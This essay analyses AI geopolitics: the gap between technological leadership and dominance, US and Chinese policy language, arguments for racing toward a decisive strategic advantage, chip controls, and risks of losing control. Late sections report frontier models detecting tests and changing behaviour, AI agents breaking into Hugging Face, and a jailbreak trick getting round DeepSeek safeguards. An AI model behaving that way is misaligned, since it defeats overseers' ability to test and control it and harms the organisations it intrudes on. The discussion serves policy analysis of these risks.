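A country is ahead if it ranks first on some measure, such as test scores or computing power. It leads if others willingly adopt its standards or trust its judgement. Nabers (2009) argues that leadership lasts when foreign elites come to see the leader's vision of international order as their own. A country is dominant if it can impose outcomes that others cannot effectively refuse.

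The economist Charles Kindleberger distinguished leadership from dominance in *Dominance and leadership in the international economy* (Kindleberger, 1978), an essay written for a volume honouring his French colleague François Perroux and better known in its 1981 version. In Perroux's sense, one country dominates another when the second must take account of whatever the first does, while the first can ignore the second. For Kindleberger, a leader takes on costs to provide public goods, which benefit everyone, including countries that paid nothing. His examples came from economic crises, when a leader keeps its market open to goods nobody else will buy and lends when other lenders have stopped.

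Kindleberger thought Britain had played this role before the First World War and the United States after 1945. Between the wars, Britain could no longer play it and the United States was unwilling to, and he blamed the depth of the Great Depression largely on their failure. The United States already had the world's largest economy by then, but it was not leading. Kindleberger admitted that leaders also twist arms and pay bribes.

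The Chinese political scientist Yan Xuetong draws a similar contrast from the ancient philosopher Xunzi. In Yan's account, a humane authority wins followers by its moral example and keeps the rules it asks others to keep. A hegemon relies on military strength and on being a dependable ally, but applies one standard to its friends and another to its enemies. Below both is the tyrant, who relies on force alone. Yan's hegemon therefore has willing followers, which distinguishes it from the "hegemonism" that Chinese officials denounce in American policy. A government that claims humane authority may be a hegemon with effective publicity, and this applies to Beijing as much as to Washington.

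Most powerful states mix persuasion with pressure, so whether followers consent does not settle whether a state is leading or dominating them. *Beyond Benevolence and Coerciveness* therefore looks at how much choice the weaker party keeps, a test taken from republican political theory, which defines freedom as not being at another's mercy. Suppose a country's hospitals all depend on one foreign AI model, and the supplier's government could order it switched off at any time. That government has power over the hospitals even if it never gives the order, but it would have very little if the hospitals could change supplier in a week.

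Fang and Zhang's definition of technological leadership is less clear than their example of the athletes. They define it as building influence by "setting and enforcing rules, standards, and frameworks", but enforcement can bring back the coercion they want to exclude. They also distinguish buying a product from following the seller. Japanese carmakers, for instance, studied Ford's assembly lines and imported American machinery, then overtook the Americans and set new standards for the industry. Yet Fang and Zhang's main example of a country that follows China is Serbia, which counts as a customer under this distinction because it bought Chinese surveillance systems for their affordable price and financing. Their better evidence is that by 2019 China had signed more than 90 agreements on technical standards with 52 countries.

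Countries can also follow more than one leader, as Singapore does. Its rules on AI resemble principles that the United States helped write at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, while its smart-city projects use technology from the Chinese companies Huawei and SenseTime. Neither the United States nor China dominates Singapore in AI as long as Singapore can use one to reduce its dependence on the other.

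### The words governments use

The shift from leadership to dominance is clearest in two American executive orders, because Trump signed both and parts of them are nearly identical. The White House's *Executive Order 13859* (2019) made it national policy to "sustain and enhance" America's "leadership position" in AI. The White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) made it policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The later order still has "American Leadership" in its title, and its opening section describes America as "the global leader in AI".

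The 2019 order also called for public trust, civil liberties, international standards and collaboration with allies. The 2025 order includes none of these among its aims, partly because it is only two pages long, compared with seven, and mainly repeals Biden's policies. The 2019 order also served American interests, since Trump wanted to open foreign markets to American companies and keep critical technology from "adversarial nations".

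| Text | Being ahead | Being followed | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order, February 2019 | "leadership position" | Collaboration with "partners and allies" | Not mentioned |
| US order, January 2025 | "global leader in AI" | Not mentioned | "global AI dominance" |
| US Action Plan, July 2025 | "the most powerful AI systems in the world" | "an enduring global alliance" | "global dominance" |
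| China's AI plan, 2017 | "the world's primary AI innovation center" | A part in setting international standards | Not mentioned |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | A global leader in secure, trustworthy and ethical AI | Promotion of Europe's approach | Not mentioned |

The Action Plan of July 2025 contains all three ideas. In its preamble, quoted by Computer Weekly, Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". On its page for the plan, *America's AI Action Plan*, the White House also says it wants Americans to find uses of AI "that the world wants to emulate", and nobody can be forced to want to emulate something. Vivek Chilukuri, one of the researchers who annotated the plan for the Washington think tank CNAS in *Noteworthy* (2025), saw "a tension" between calling for dominance and asking allies to build on American technology. Foreign governments were already worried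 about depending on American cloud companies, and he expected that worry to extend to AI.

China's 2017 plan is mainly about being ahead. Its goal for 2030, in Fang and Zhang's summary, is to lead in "theory, technology, and applications". Abiri notes that in 2018 Xi told officials to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies. The phrase is military, but it describes a position, not what China would do with it. In its public statements on AI governance, Beijing opposes technological monopolies and exclusive blocs. But China trails in chips, which gives it an obvious interest in opposing monopolies, so these statements don't reveal how it would behave if it were ahead.

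Whether a president speaks of leadership or dominance is also a poor guide to his policy. In his farewell address of January 2025, Biden said that America, not China, "must lead the world" in developing AI. That same month his administration proposed the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of rules limiting how much computing power other countries could obtain, including many friendly ones. Janet Egan of CNAS writes that it "sparked backlash from allies and partners". Trump, who prefers the word dominance, withdrew the framework and set out to sell American technology abroad, though he also threatened countries that would not go along with his export controls.

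### What there is to lead

In July 2025 Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, and Jim Mitre of RAND argued in *The Real AI Race* (Foreign Affairs) that America needed more than innovation to compete with China. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, they summarised the argument as five simultaneous races. They thought the United States had an edge in the first and a more precarious position in the rest.

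| Race | Their view of the position in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| To build the most capable AI | A narrow American lead, with Chinese models months behind |
| To use AI in defence and intelligence | China better placed to move commercial technology into its army |
| To use AI throughout the economy | America ahead in software, China in factories and robots |
| To supply the world's AI infrastructure | America focused on rich countries, China moving into poorer ones |
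| To the bottom | Both tempted to neglect safety, and both better off avoiding it |

No single ranking can settle who leads in AI. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), Kahl put American companies' share of the world's AI computing power at about 70 percent and Chinese companies' at about 10 percent. But he judged that for routine work, such as summarising documents or answering customers, the best American and Chinese models already differed only marginally. An edge in one area, he wrote, "does not automatically translate" into an edge elsewhere. He therefore expected an uneven split, in which American companies sell the most advanced services while Chinese companies spread cheaper technology abroad and put AI into machines.

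In *The Great AI Game*, Späth (2026) thinks the contest between the two largest powers really is "first-past-the-post", a struggle for global hegemony decided by the best models, the most computing power and the best researchers. Other countries can get AI that is good enough without building frontier models. Because a few suppliers control each stage of production, the realistic choice for these countries is "managed dependency", in which they choose their suppliers, spread their purchases and negotiate terms. He also notes that freely available models have repeatedly caught up with the frontier within months. This is hard to reconcile with his view that the best models will help decide the superpowers' contest, unless developers learn to stop others from copying their models.

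David Sacks equated winning with market share. If 80 percent of the world used American technology, he said, "that's winning", and if 80 percent used Chinese technology, that would be losing. This measure has the merit of not relying on test scores. It also explains why he invoked the race with China to justify selling advanced chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which would make little sense if the goal were to protect a lead by withholding technology.

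The American share of the AI market is harder to calculate than it sounds, because customers can combine chips, cloud services and models from different countries. Suppose 90 percent of the world's users rely on American chips, 60 percent on American cloud services and 40 percent on American models. The American share is at most 40 percent if a user counts only when every layer is American, but at least 90 percent if one American layer is enough. Sacks could therefore report victory or defeat depending on how he counted users.

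A large market share does not necessarily bring followers or power. A company in Nairobi may use an American model because it is cheap this month and drop it when a cheaper one comes out. Arbel and Tokson point out that AI products show few network effects, meaning they don't gain much usefulness as more people join, the way a telephone network does. Customers therefore have less reason to stay. Market share confers power mainly when switching is expensive, for example when a government has moved its records to one company's system and trained its staff to use it.

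### Inventing and spreading

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the country that best spreads a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, gains more than the country that invents it. These technologies raise productivity only after they spread through many industries, which takes a long time. Ding therefore thinks governments are wrong to judge technological leadership by which country makes the breakthrough in a new industry.

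German companies dominated the chemical industry in the nineteenth century, with breakthroughs in synthetic dyes and medicines. They relied on highly trained chemists making products in batches, a method that did not spread widely. The United States made chemical engineering a separate discipline, so its universities could teach large numbers of engineers the steps that many processes share, such as distilling and filtering. Factories in many industries could then employ these engineers. Fang and Zhang, who retell the case from Ding's work, treat the United States as the eventual leader in chemicals.

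Faster adoption can quickly outweigh an earlier start. In an invented example, one country gets a new AI system first but needs 20 years to spread it through its economy, so adoption grows by 5 percentage points a year. Its rival gets the system eight months later but needs only 12 years, so adoption there grows by about 8.3 points a year. The rival overtakes 20 months after the first country began, when each has reached about 8 percent. After ten years, adoption is 50 percent in the first country and about 78 percent in the second. A government that spent all its effort on lengthening the eight-month lead would have neglected the speed of adoption, which matters more in this example.

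The argument is limited to economic growth over decades. A spy agency can benefit from finding a flaw in its rival's software without the whole economy adopting the tool that found it. Recursive self-improvement could also make the early months much more valuable than they were for dyes or electricity.

People who accept Ding's theory can still disagree about who is ahead. Ding thought China was weaker than the United States at turning new technology into standard products across many industries. Kahl and Mitre emphasise that China installs more industrial robots than any other country and runs "dark factories" that need no human workers. Both could be right if China spreads AI quickly through manufacturing but slowly through hospitals, offices and small firms. Comparing how many companies in each industry use AI, and how much more they produce with it, would tell us more than comparing models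 again.

The American government accepts part of the argument. In the Action Plan, the White House identified "limited and slow adoption" as the main obstacle to benefiting from AI, and blamed it partly on distrust of the technology and a lack of clear standards for managing risk. This reasoning supports some safety rules, although the plan is better known for removing them. The technology analyst Dan Wang, whom the Lowy Institute quotes, would rather the two countries tried to "win the AI future" than the AI race. He thinks that for the United States this means building more power stations, reviving manufacturing and getting companies to use existing AI.

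### Hard cases

Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Arbel and Tokson think most knowledge about AI leaks quickly, but they treat this technology as an exception. ASML's lead has lasted because it depends on enormous investment and on manufacturing skills that nobody can copy from a paper. The Dutch are ahead, but the US government holds much of the resulting power. It pressed the Dutch government to keep the machines from China and can restrict the American parts inside them.

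This power is real, but it is mostly the power to deny China technology. The United States and its allies can stop a Chinese factory from getting an EUV machine, but they cannot use that control to make Beijing adopt a safety rule or give up AI. China can also respond, and Ruby Scanlon of CNAS mentions a $43 billion Chinese drive to develop EUV machines at home. She warns that blunt American restrictions could cost American and allied companies revenue that funds their research.

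It is also hard to tell whether allies are following the United States or giving way to it. The White House wants them to "follow U.S. controls" and not sell China what American companies may not. If they do sell, the plan recommends tariffs and a rule that extends American controls to foreign goods made with American technology. A government that restricts exports because it shares the fear of China is following, but it might issue identical regulations if it were giving way to avoid a tariff. Emily Kilcrease, also of CNAS, would offer allies more rewards, such as faster export licences, because controls on foreign companies are the hardest to enforce.

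Fang and Zhang say that the EU is leading in the ethics of AI but is not a leader, because few countries outside it truly follow its model. This underrates the EU's influence on privacy law. Brazil and several other countries wrote data protection laws that closely resemble Europe's, and Europe did not use troops or tariffs to make them do it. Fang and Zhang's claim is more plausible for AI so far. The EU can also impose its rules on any company that wants European customers, much as California did with carmakers, but it can't compel a company that would rather leave the market than comply. The EU's decision to delay part of the AI Act suggests that its officials know this.

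Chinese open-weight models can make China influential without making it dominant, because a developer cannot raise the price of open weights or cut anyone off. In July 2025, Caleb Withers of CNAS judged that these models were ahead of American ones in both ability and use. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) suggests that American restrictions may have made such models more valuable, because developers without the best infrastructure need systems they can adapt and run locally. On this view, leadership may come to depend on "whose ecosystems become the foundations on which others build".

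Building on a country's model is different from following that country. An engineer who adapts a Chinese model for Brazilian farmers doesn't accept Chinese policy by doing so, but the model's weights still reflect its developer's choices about censored subjects. The White House wants the Commerce Department to test Chinese models for the Communist Party's talking points, and Michael Depp of CNAS would also support groups that train these views out of the models and release the results. Because outsiders can remove these views, an open model is a weak means of control, though many users will never remove them.

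Huawei was a leading supplier of 5G mobile networks when the United States campaigned to keep it out of other countries' systems. Britain, Australia and Canada restricted or banned its equipment. Fang and Zhang begin with the puzzle of why governments followed the United States when China was ahead in 5G. Those that did shared its worry about Chinese surveillance, while many others, including Malaysia, Ecuador and Kenya, went on using Chinese equipment. American influence was therefore strongest where trust already existed, and the Diffusion Framework later strained that trust by applying restrictions to friendly countries.

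### The case that governments confuse the two

Critics of American AI policy combine several claims that are easier to assess separately.

1. Governments treat leadership and dominance as the same goal.
2. Being ahead in AI does not by itself bring dominance.
3. A government that thinks it does will overvalue first place and take more risks to reach it.
4. Other governments will take the talk of dominance seriously. Rivals will hurry, and allies will look for alternatives.
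5. The confusion therefore makes the competition more dangerous.

The evidence for the first claim is good for American documents since 2025 and thin for Chinese and European ones. Even the American evidence shows only that officials mix the words "leadership" and "dominance", not that they mix the ideas.

Current leads in AI do not give the leader control over its rivals. American companies have most of the world's computing power, yet the US government could not stop China from developing models within months of the frontier. The argument about leadership and dominance also depends partly on a separate question, whether a future system could give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to override all rivals.

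The third follows from RAND's game between two countries, in which each is more tempted to rush the worse second place looks. The American government has been less consistent than this predicts. In December 2025, Trump decided to allow sales of the H200 chip to China. Kahl thought this reflected a belief that selling "good enough" chips would earn money and spread American standards without endangering America's lead.

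The fourth claim has some support, mostly from allies. Chilukuri describes their unease about American cloud companies, and Geoffrey Gertz of CNAS says that American trade policy has made partners doubt whether they can trust the United States. The evidence about China is weaker, since Beijing wanted its own chips and models before any American order mentioned dominance, and American export controls probably worried it more than talk of dominance did. The evidence therefore supports a modest conclusion, that talk of dominance makes an existing rivalry somewhat more dangerous and loses the United States some goodwill among its allies.

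### Three replies

One reply to the charge that officials confuse leadership with dominance is that some of them mean exactly what they say. People who hope for willing partners do not use a phrase like "unquestioned and unchallenged." The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, in an essay quoted by Transformer, wrote that the greatest risk of AI is that "China wins global dominance" and the West does not. Someone who thinks that one side or the other must dominate has not confused the two ideas, and explaining the difference will not change their course. The disagreement is then about whether dominance is possible and whether seeking it is wise. But if these officials do mean dominance, other countries have more reason to be alarmed.

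"AI dominance" may often be a slogan for large sales, much as Trump's officials say "energy dominance" when they want the United States to produce and export more oil and gas. Sacks's 80 percent fits this milder reading well. But a foreign government still has to guess which meaning applies, and a cautious one will prepare for the worse one.

A second reply is that a country must lead in ability before it can set rules. The White House expects in its Action Plan that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards". Fang and Zhang partly agree, since they count strong technology among the things a leader needs. Engineers tend to adopt the tools that the best laboratories use, which is how PyTorch and TensorFlow, software from Meta and Google for building AI models, became common worldwide. A country without advanced models may also write rules that miss the real dangers,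 because it has never had to handle them.

A country can set rules without being first. Britain organised the Bletchley Park summit without having an independent company at the frontier, and European privacy law spread although Europe had no equivalent of Google. Rule-making seems to require enough expertise to be credible and something that others want, such as a large market or a trusted institution. Falling far behind would weaken American influence over AI standards, but it doesn't follow that the United States needs a wider lead than it has, or that it must suspend its own safety rules to influence international ones.

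The most scholarly reply comes from hegemonic stability theory, which holds that an open and stable world economy needs one predominant state. *Hegemonic stability theory* quotes Kindleberger as writing that "there has to be a stabilizer, one stabilizer". Small countries will each leave the stabilizing to others, so only a very large one has both the power and the motive to do it. The political scientists Robert Gilpin and Stephen Krasner accepted this reasoning but put more weight on states' concern for their own power.

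Suppose a public good costs 20 and is worth 100 to the world, with the benefit divided among countries in proportion to the size of their economies. A country with a quarter of the world economy gains 25, so it will pay the whole cost even if nobody helps. In a world of ten equal economies, each country gains only 10, so none will pay for the good alone. Research on how to keep AI under control resembles such a good if its results are published, since every country benefits from fewer disasters. A large AI power might therefore pay for this research when small ones would not.

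This is the best argument for linking leadership to predominance, but it links leadership to size. The large country in the example pays because it has a large stake in the result, and it doesn't need the power to make others obey. Two countries with a quarter of the world economy each would also have reason to pay, although each might wait for the other to go first. Size also doesn't guarantee leadership, since the United States was large enough to lead between the wars but did not.

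Scholars have argued about the theory since the 1970s. Gowa (2011) recounts in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups* that critics concluded a stable world economy does not need a hegemon and might even be better off without one, but Gowa thinks they overstated their case. Cohen (2008) opens *A Really Big Question*, a chapter on the subject, with Kindleberger's line about the stabilizer, followed by a remark by the political economist Robert Cox: "Theory is always for someone and for some purpose." A theory that the world needs one predominant power is convenient for that power, which is a reason to check the theory against history rather than dismiss it.

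### Leadership as reliability

Arbel and Tokson want the United States to keep seeking leadership, but to define it as having AI that is "genuinely more useful, capable, reliable, and safe". They think American companies could profit from a reputation for such AI while the government kept its ordinary power to regulate. The proposal resembles the EU's stated aim of leading in trustworthy AI, except that the United States also has the most capable models.

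The distinction between leadership and dominance has a commercial basis, since customers care about more than how capable a model is. A bank that uses AI to approve payments may prefer a slightly weaker model that fails less often. Egan adds a political reason. A few major accidents set back nuclear power by decades, and she fears that a large AI accident could do the same to public trust and to American leadership.

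The definition is best understood as a way of choosing what to lead in, and it still leaves hard choices. Capability remains on the list, and the definition does not settle whether to spend another month testing a model to make it safer if that would let a rival release first. A company could also win a reputation for safety through advertising unless outside evaluators check its claims. And a reputation for reliability is little protection against a hostile state that uses a less reliable model to attack power stations.

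Aviation offers a precedent for both having and losing this kind of leadership. For decades, other governments largely trusted the American regulator's judgement of whether Boeing aircraft were safe. In March 2019, a 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, less than five months after another had crashed off Indonesia. China grounded the aircraft the next day, the EU a day later, and the American regulator a day after that. European officials later insisted on their own review before letting the 737 MAX fly again. Boeing was still one of the two companies that built most of the world's large airliners, but foreign regulators no longer relied on American certification without checking it themselves.

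## Whether being first would give lasting dominance

Today's leads in AI do not let their holders dictate to rivals, but a more powerful system might. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a decisive strategic advantage, which he defined as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination" (as given in *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's 2014 reading guide to the relevant chapter). Advocates of racing seldom use the term, but the most ambitious of them rely on the idea.

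### The argument for racing

Bostrom asked whether one AI project could get far enough ahead to decide the future alone, but he was not urging any country to try. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, did urge it in June 2024, in "The Free World Must Prevail," a section of *Situational Awareness*. Anthropic made a milder version of the case in *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026. The strongest version of the argument has five premises.

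1. Some level of AI would give a decisive strategic advantage. Aschenbrenner writes that countries with superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't".
2. The first to reach that level would hold it alone long enough to use it. Bostrom thought this likelier if AI improved very quickly near the end, because a small head start would then become a large gap in ability.
3. The builder could control the system. Aschenbrenner expects this to be hard, and wants a lead of about two years so that there is time to get it right.
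4. The right country would use it better than its rival. Anthropic wants the rules for AI to come from "democratically elected governments, not authoritarian regimes".
5. Racing raises that country's chance of getting there first.

Anthropic does not endorse all of this. It says the competition has no finish line and expects "an ongoing contest for advantage". It describes two versions of 2028. In one, the United States has tightened its controls on chips, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and democracies set the norms. In the other, the United States has taken no further action, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China gains the advantage by putting them to use faster and selling them more cheaply.

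A country can try to stay ahead in AI by moving faster or by slowing its rival, and Anthropic's paper is mostly about slowing China. The company recommends stopping China from getting American chips through loopholes, preventing distillation, and exporting American AI. It does not recommend dropping any safety rule.

### Whether AI could defeat a nuclear power

Aschenbrenner's example of a decisive advantage is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in. An American-led coalition, which he estimates had a 20- to 30-year lead in military technology, destroyed that army in 100 hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He expects superintelligent researchers to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years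 could be just as decisive.

If a century of progress takes ten years, each year of lead is worth ten ordinary years, so a lead of two or three years would equal the 20 to 30 year gap in the Gulf War. A six-month lead would be worth only five ordinary years. For it to be worth 20, military progress would have to run at 40 times its usual speed. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months might be enough anyway if AI improved itself fast enough, because one side would have greatly superhuman systems while the other had roughly human-level ones.

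China has nuclear weapons, which Iraq lacked. A nuclear deterrent works as long as its owner can retaliate after the worst attack an enemy can make, so nuclear powers hide missiles in submarines and on trucks. An attacker must destroy nearly all of them at once, since a handful of surviving warheads could kill millions of people. If a country has 200 launchers and an attacker has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each one, the attacker has only about a 13 percent chance of destroying all 200.

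Aschenbrenner imagines sensors that locate the quietest submarines, millions of mouse-sized drones that sabotage launchers, and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Such a breakthrough would work against many launchers at once, so their chances of survival would not be independent.

Others doubt that it would work. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could protect a deterrent even against a superintelligence. Arbel and Tokson point out that many of China's nuclear systems are not connected to networks, so hackers cannot easily disrupt them. The defender could also use its own advanced AI, perhaps a few months older, to hide its submarines better. The leader would still have to build the drones and interceptors. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites work by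 Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe suggesting that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, which a better model does not immediately provide.

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but this did not give it control over its main rival, the Soviet Union. Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948 despite the American monopoly. The Americans had few bombs and were reluctant to use them, so a more ruthless government might have gained more from the same lead.

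Winning a war is also easier than controlling the loser. Mateusz, in a critique of the argument written at the research group Convergence Analysis, notes that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and failed to get the governments it wanted. In an online discussion of Grace's guide, one reader cited Cortés and Pizarro as counterexamples, since each overthrew an empire with a few hundred men. Others replied that disease and local allies were a large part of why they won. A country with superintelligence might also find allies inside its rival, but it could not count on them.

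None of this proves that a decisive system is impossible. Rendall and colleagues compare people speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a fair warning both to those who are certain that deterrence will hold and to those planning on its failure.

### Why a rival might strike early

A government that expects a rival to gain irresistible power has a reason to act while it still can, and may do so even if it is wrong about the rival. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, writes that a large American lead could look to China like "a closing window". Aschenbrenner expects tremendous incentives for first strikes, because each side would want to disable the other's data centres before the other gained a permanent lead.

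Rendall and colleagues give several reasons why a government might not strike. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. A cyberattack might not do enough damage, and bombing the data centres of a nuclear power is an extreme response to what looks like ordinary computing. But the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and a government might take the same risk if it saw its rival's AI rapidly improving itself. The danger is greater because Taiwan, which China claims, produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

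Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed using the threat of attack as a deterrent. Under what they call mutual assured AI malfunction, each power would sabotage any project that seemed about to produce superintelligence, so nobody would start one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might gain some time. But as methods improve, developers will eventually no longer need huge data centres, which are the easiest targets. If a project also became secure against hackers, missiles would be the only remaining threat, and a government might fire them at the wrong building.

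The prospect of a decisive advantage makes the prize for winning larger, but it also makes racing more dangerous. If an American official persuades Beijing that the first country to reach superintelligence will rule the rest, Beijing has a reason to attack.

### How long a lead lasts

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether any single level of AI would be decisive. A very advanced system might overwhelm a country with today's technology but not one whose AI is only slightly worse. In that case, the size of the lead matters more than who arrives first, and a country could be first at every stage without ever getting far enough ahead to dominate.

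Leads in AI have been short. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model that reasons at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but four months later DeepSeek released R1, which reasons in a similar way. Arbel and Tokson think that just knowing o1 existed helped competitors, because it showed them that the approach worked and was worth their effort.

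The four months separate two public releases, however, and a government that wanted a decisive advantage might never release its best system, leaving rivals with no demonstration to learn from. Anthropic already held one model back in April 2026, when it gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners.

The same limit applies to distillation. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic counted are evidence of an organised effort to learn from Claude, but the count does not show how much ability the Chinese companies gained. Another sign that the practice is common is that DeepSeek's V3 model repeatedly identified itself as ChatGPT, as Arbel and Tokson note. But a developer can distil only a model that it can question.

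A developer that keeps its model private gives up the sales that fund its research. Grace observes that the inventor of writing would have been unwise to hoard it in the hope of seizing power, because writing was worth more when others used it too. A government could replace the lost revenue, but the project would then be closer to a weapons programme than an industry.

The leader would also have to guard against theft. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a scale of five security levels, on which only the highest stops a determined attack by a well-resourced state. They put AI companies at level two or three and doubt that any quick fix could raise them to four or five within months. Aschenbrenner also thinks security is weak. He thinks someone could pass on the key methods "in a one-hour call", and warns that China could steal a finished model outright. He therefore wants the laboratories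 locked down, but until that happens, his evidence undermines the claim that the leader would keep its advantage to itself.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The best reply is that past leads are a poor guide if AI begins to do the research. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect that once AI can replace human researchers, it will compress decades of progress into years or months. The same lead in time would then mean a much larger lead in ability.

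Suppose a rival is always eight months behind the leader and some measure of AI's ability doubles every year. The leader's system is then about 1.6 times as capable as the rival's. If the doubling time falls to two months, it is 16 times as capable. The rival will still reach the leader's present level in eight months, but until then it faces a far stronger opponent.

The gap closes again if progress runs into a limit, such as a shortage of hardware or electricity, because the rival keeps improving while the leader waits. The leader would have to turn its advantage into lasting control before then. China may run short of electricity later than the United States, since Aschenbrenner estimates that China built about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total.

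Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who contributed to Grace's guide, objected more generally in 2014 that a small group with a better technology still does less research than the rest of the world combined, so it usually sells the technology and others catch up. He calculated that a project with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else. The objection has weakened as budgets have grown. By the same arithmetic, a project with $100 billion would need a hundredfold rise, which is still enormous.

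Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project might end up in charge even if AI progress is gradual, though he later wrote that the original argument contained a big mistake. The usual view is that if progress is gradual, other projects will always be only slightly less powerful than the leader, and coalitions will form against it.

### What chip controls could add

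In May 2026 Anthropic estimated that American models were "at least several months" ahead of the best Chinese ones, but admitted such estimates are uncertain. The gap in computing power is much wider. According to one analysis Anthropic cites, Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Another estimates that with stricter controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

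Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of six each year. A country with one-eleventh of the leader's computing power would then reach each level about 16 months after the leader, as long as it learned the same methods. That is within the 12 to 24 month lead that Anthropic hopes for.

The actual gap is smaller, and Anthropic blames distillation and access to American chips. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their main models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. This did not break the export rules, which covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close this loophole, but by May the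 Senate had not passed the bill.

The Commerce Department has since acted without Congress. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (the law firm Morrison Foerster, 2026, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*). Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to this computing power entirely, according to unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026).

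If Moonshot now releases a major model every six months, its newest model is three months old on average. Releasing one every year would raise that average to six months, adding about three months to Moonshot's average lag. The lag would grow further if each new model were also a smaller improvement. That would be a real gain for the United States, but not on the scale of the Gulf War. The gain also depends on a complete loss of access, and the department can still grant licences.

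Chinese developers may partly compensate with better methods. Arbel and Tokson think o1 helped them do so by moving the competition away from sheer computing power and towards clever training, where they could innovate. Anthropic replies that finding better methods also takes many experiments, and therefore chips. Both effects are probably real. If AI takes over more of the research, Anthropic's point becomes stronger, because the number of AI systems a country can run to do research will depend on how many chips it has.

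### Who would control the winner's AI

A country has a decisive advantage only if its own system obeys it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find that very fast self-improvement, the best reason to think a short lead could become lasting dominance, also gives engineers the least time to notice and correct a system that is pursuing the wrong goals. The faster the leader pulls away from its rival, the more likely it is to lose control of its system, which is the most serious problem with the argument that being first would give lasting dominance.

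In a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, a developer has a safety range, meaning the level of AI capability it can handle safely, and a capability frontier, meaning the level it has reached. Tests can warn the developer when the frontier is about to leave the safety range. But a warning is useful only if the developer can stop, and a developer in a race may feel that it can't. Racing therefore wastes much of the safety research meant to make the race survivable. If racing doubles the speed of progress, researchers also have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

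Advocates of speed reply that researchers need powerful models to study, and that powerful models can do safety research. Both arguments are reasonable, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have based plans on them. These arguments support building each generation of models, but not moving to the next as quickly as possible.

An obedient system would not remove every danger either. Its owners could misuse it, a frightened rival could start a war, and companies and governments could gradually hand over decisions to AI until people no longer controlled the result. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that society deals with such problems through laws, treaties and public debate, which better AI can speed up only a little.

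Nobody knows how likely a loss of control is. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. They add that frontier systems can now often detect when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour, which makes reassuring test results harder to trust. METR's reviewers were reassured mainly by the limited abilities of Anthropic's current models, and that reason would not apply to a system capable of defeating a great power.

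There is still an argument for wanting the more careful country to be first. Amodei, whom Bauschard quotes, warns that Chinese projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". Anthropic cites a government test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. Anthropic also reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results by 2025.

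This evidence concerns misuse and openness more than control. A model that refuses to help criminals might still pursue goals of its own, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 belonged to OpenAI. Bauschard thinks Amodei contradicts himself, because Amodei fears that advanced AI could escape human control but assumes in the passage on China that a government would keep control of it as a weapon. The two fears are consistent if they describe different possible futures. But then the full benefit of victory and the full danger of losing control cannot both happen, so nobody can count both in full.

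### Whether any country should dominate

The case against an authoritarian winner rests on what AI could let a dictator do, not on Americans being better people. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police officers and informers, who may refuse orders or change sides. Anthropic argues that powerful AI could remove this limit. It points to Xinjiang, where China's security agencies already use facial recognition and biometric records to watch the population on a scale that people alone could not manage.

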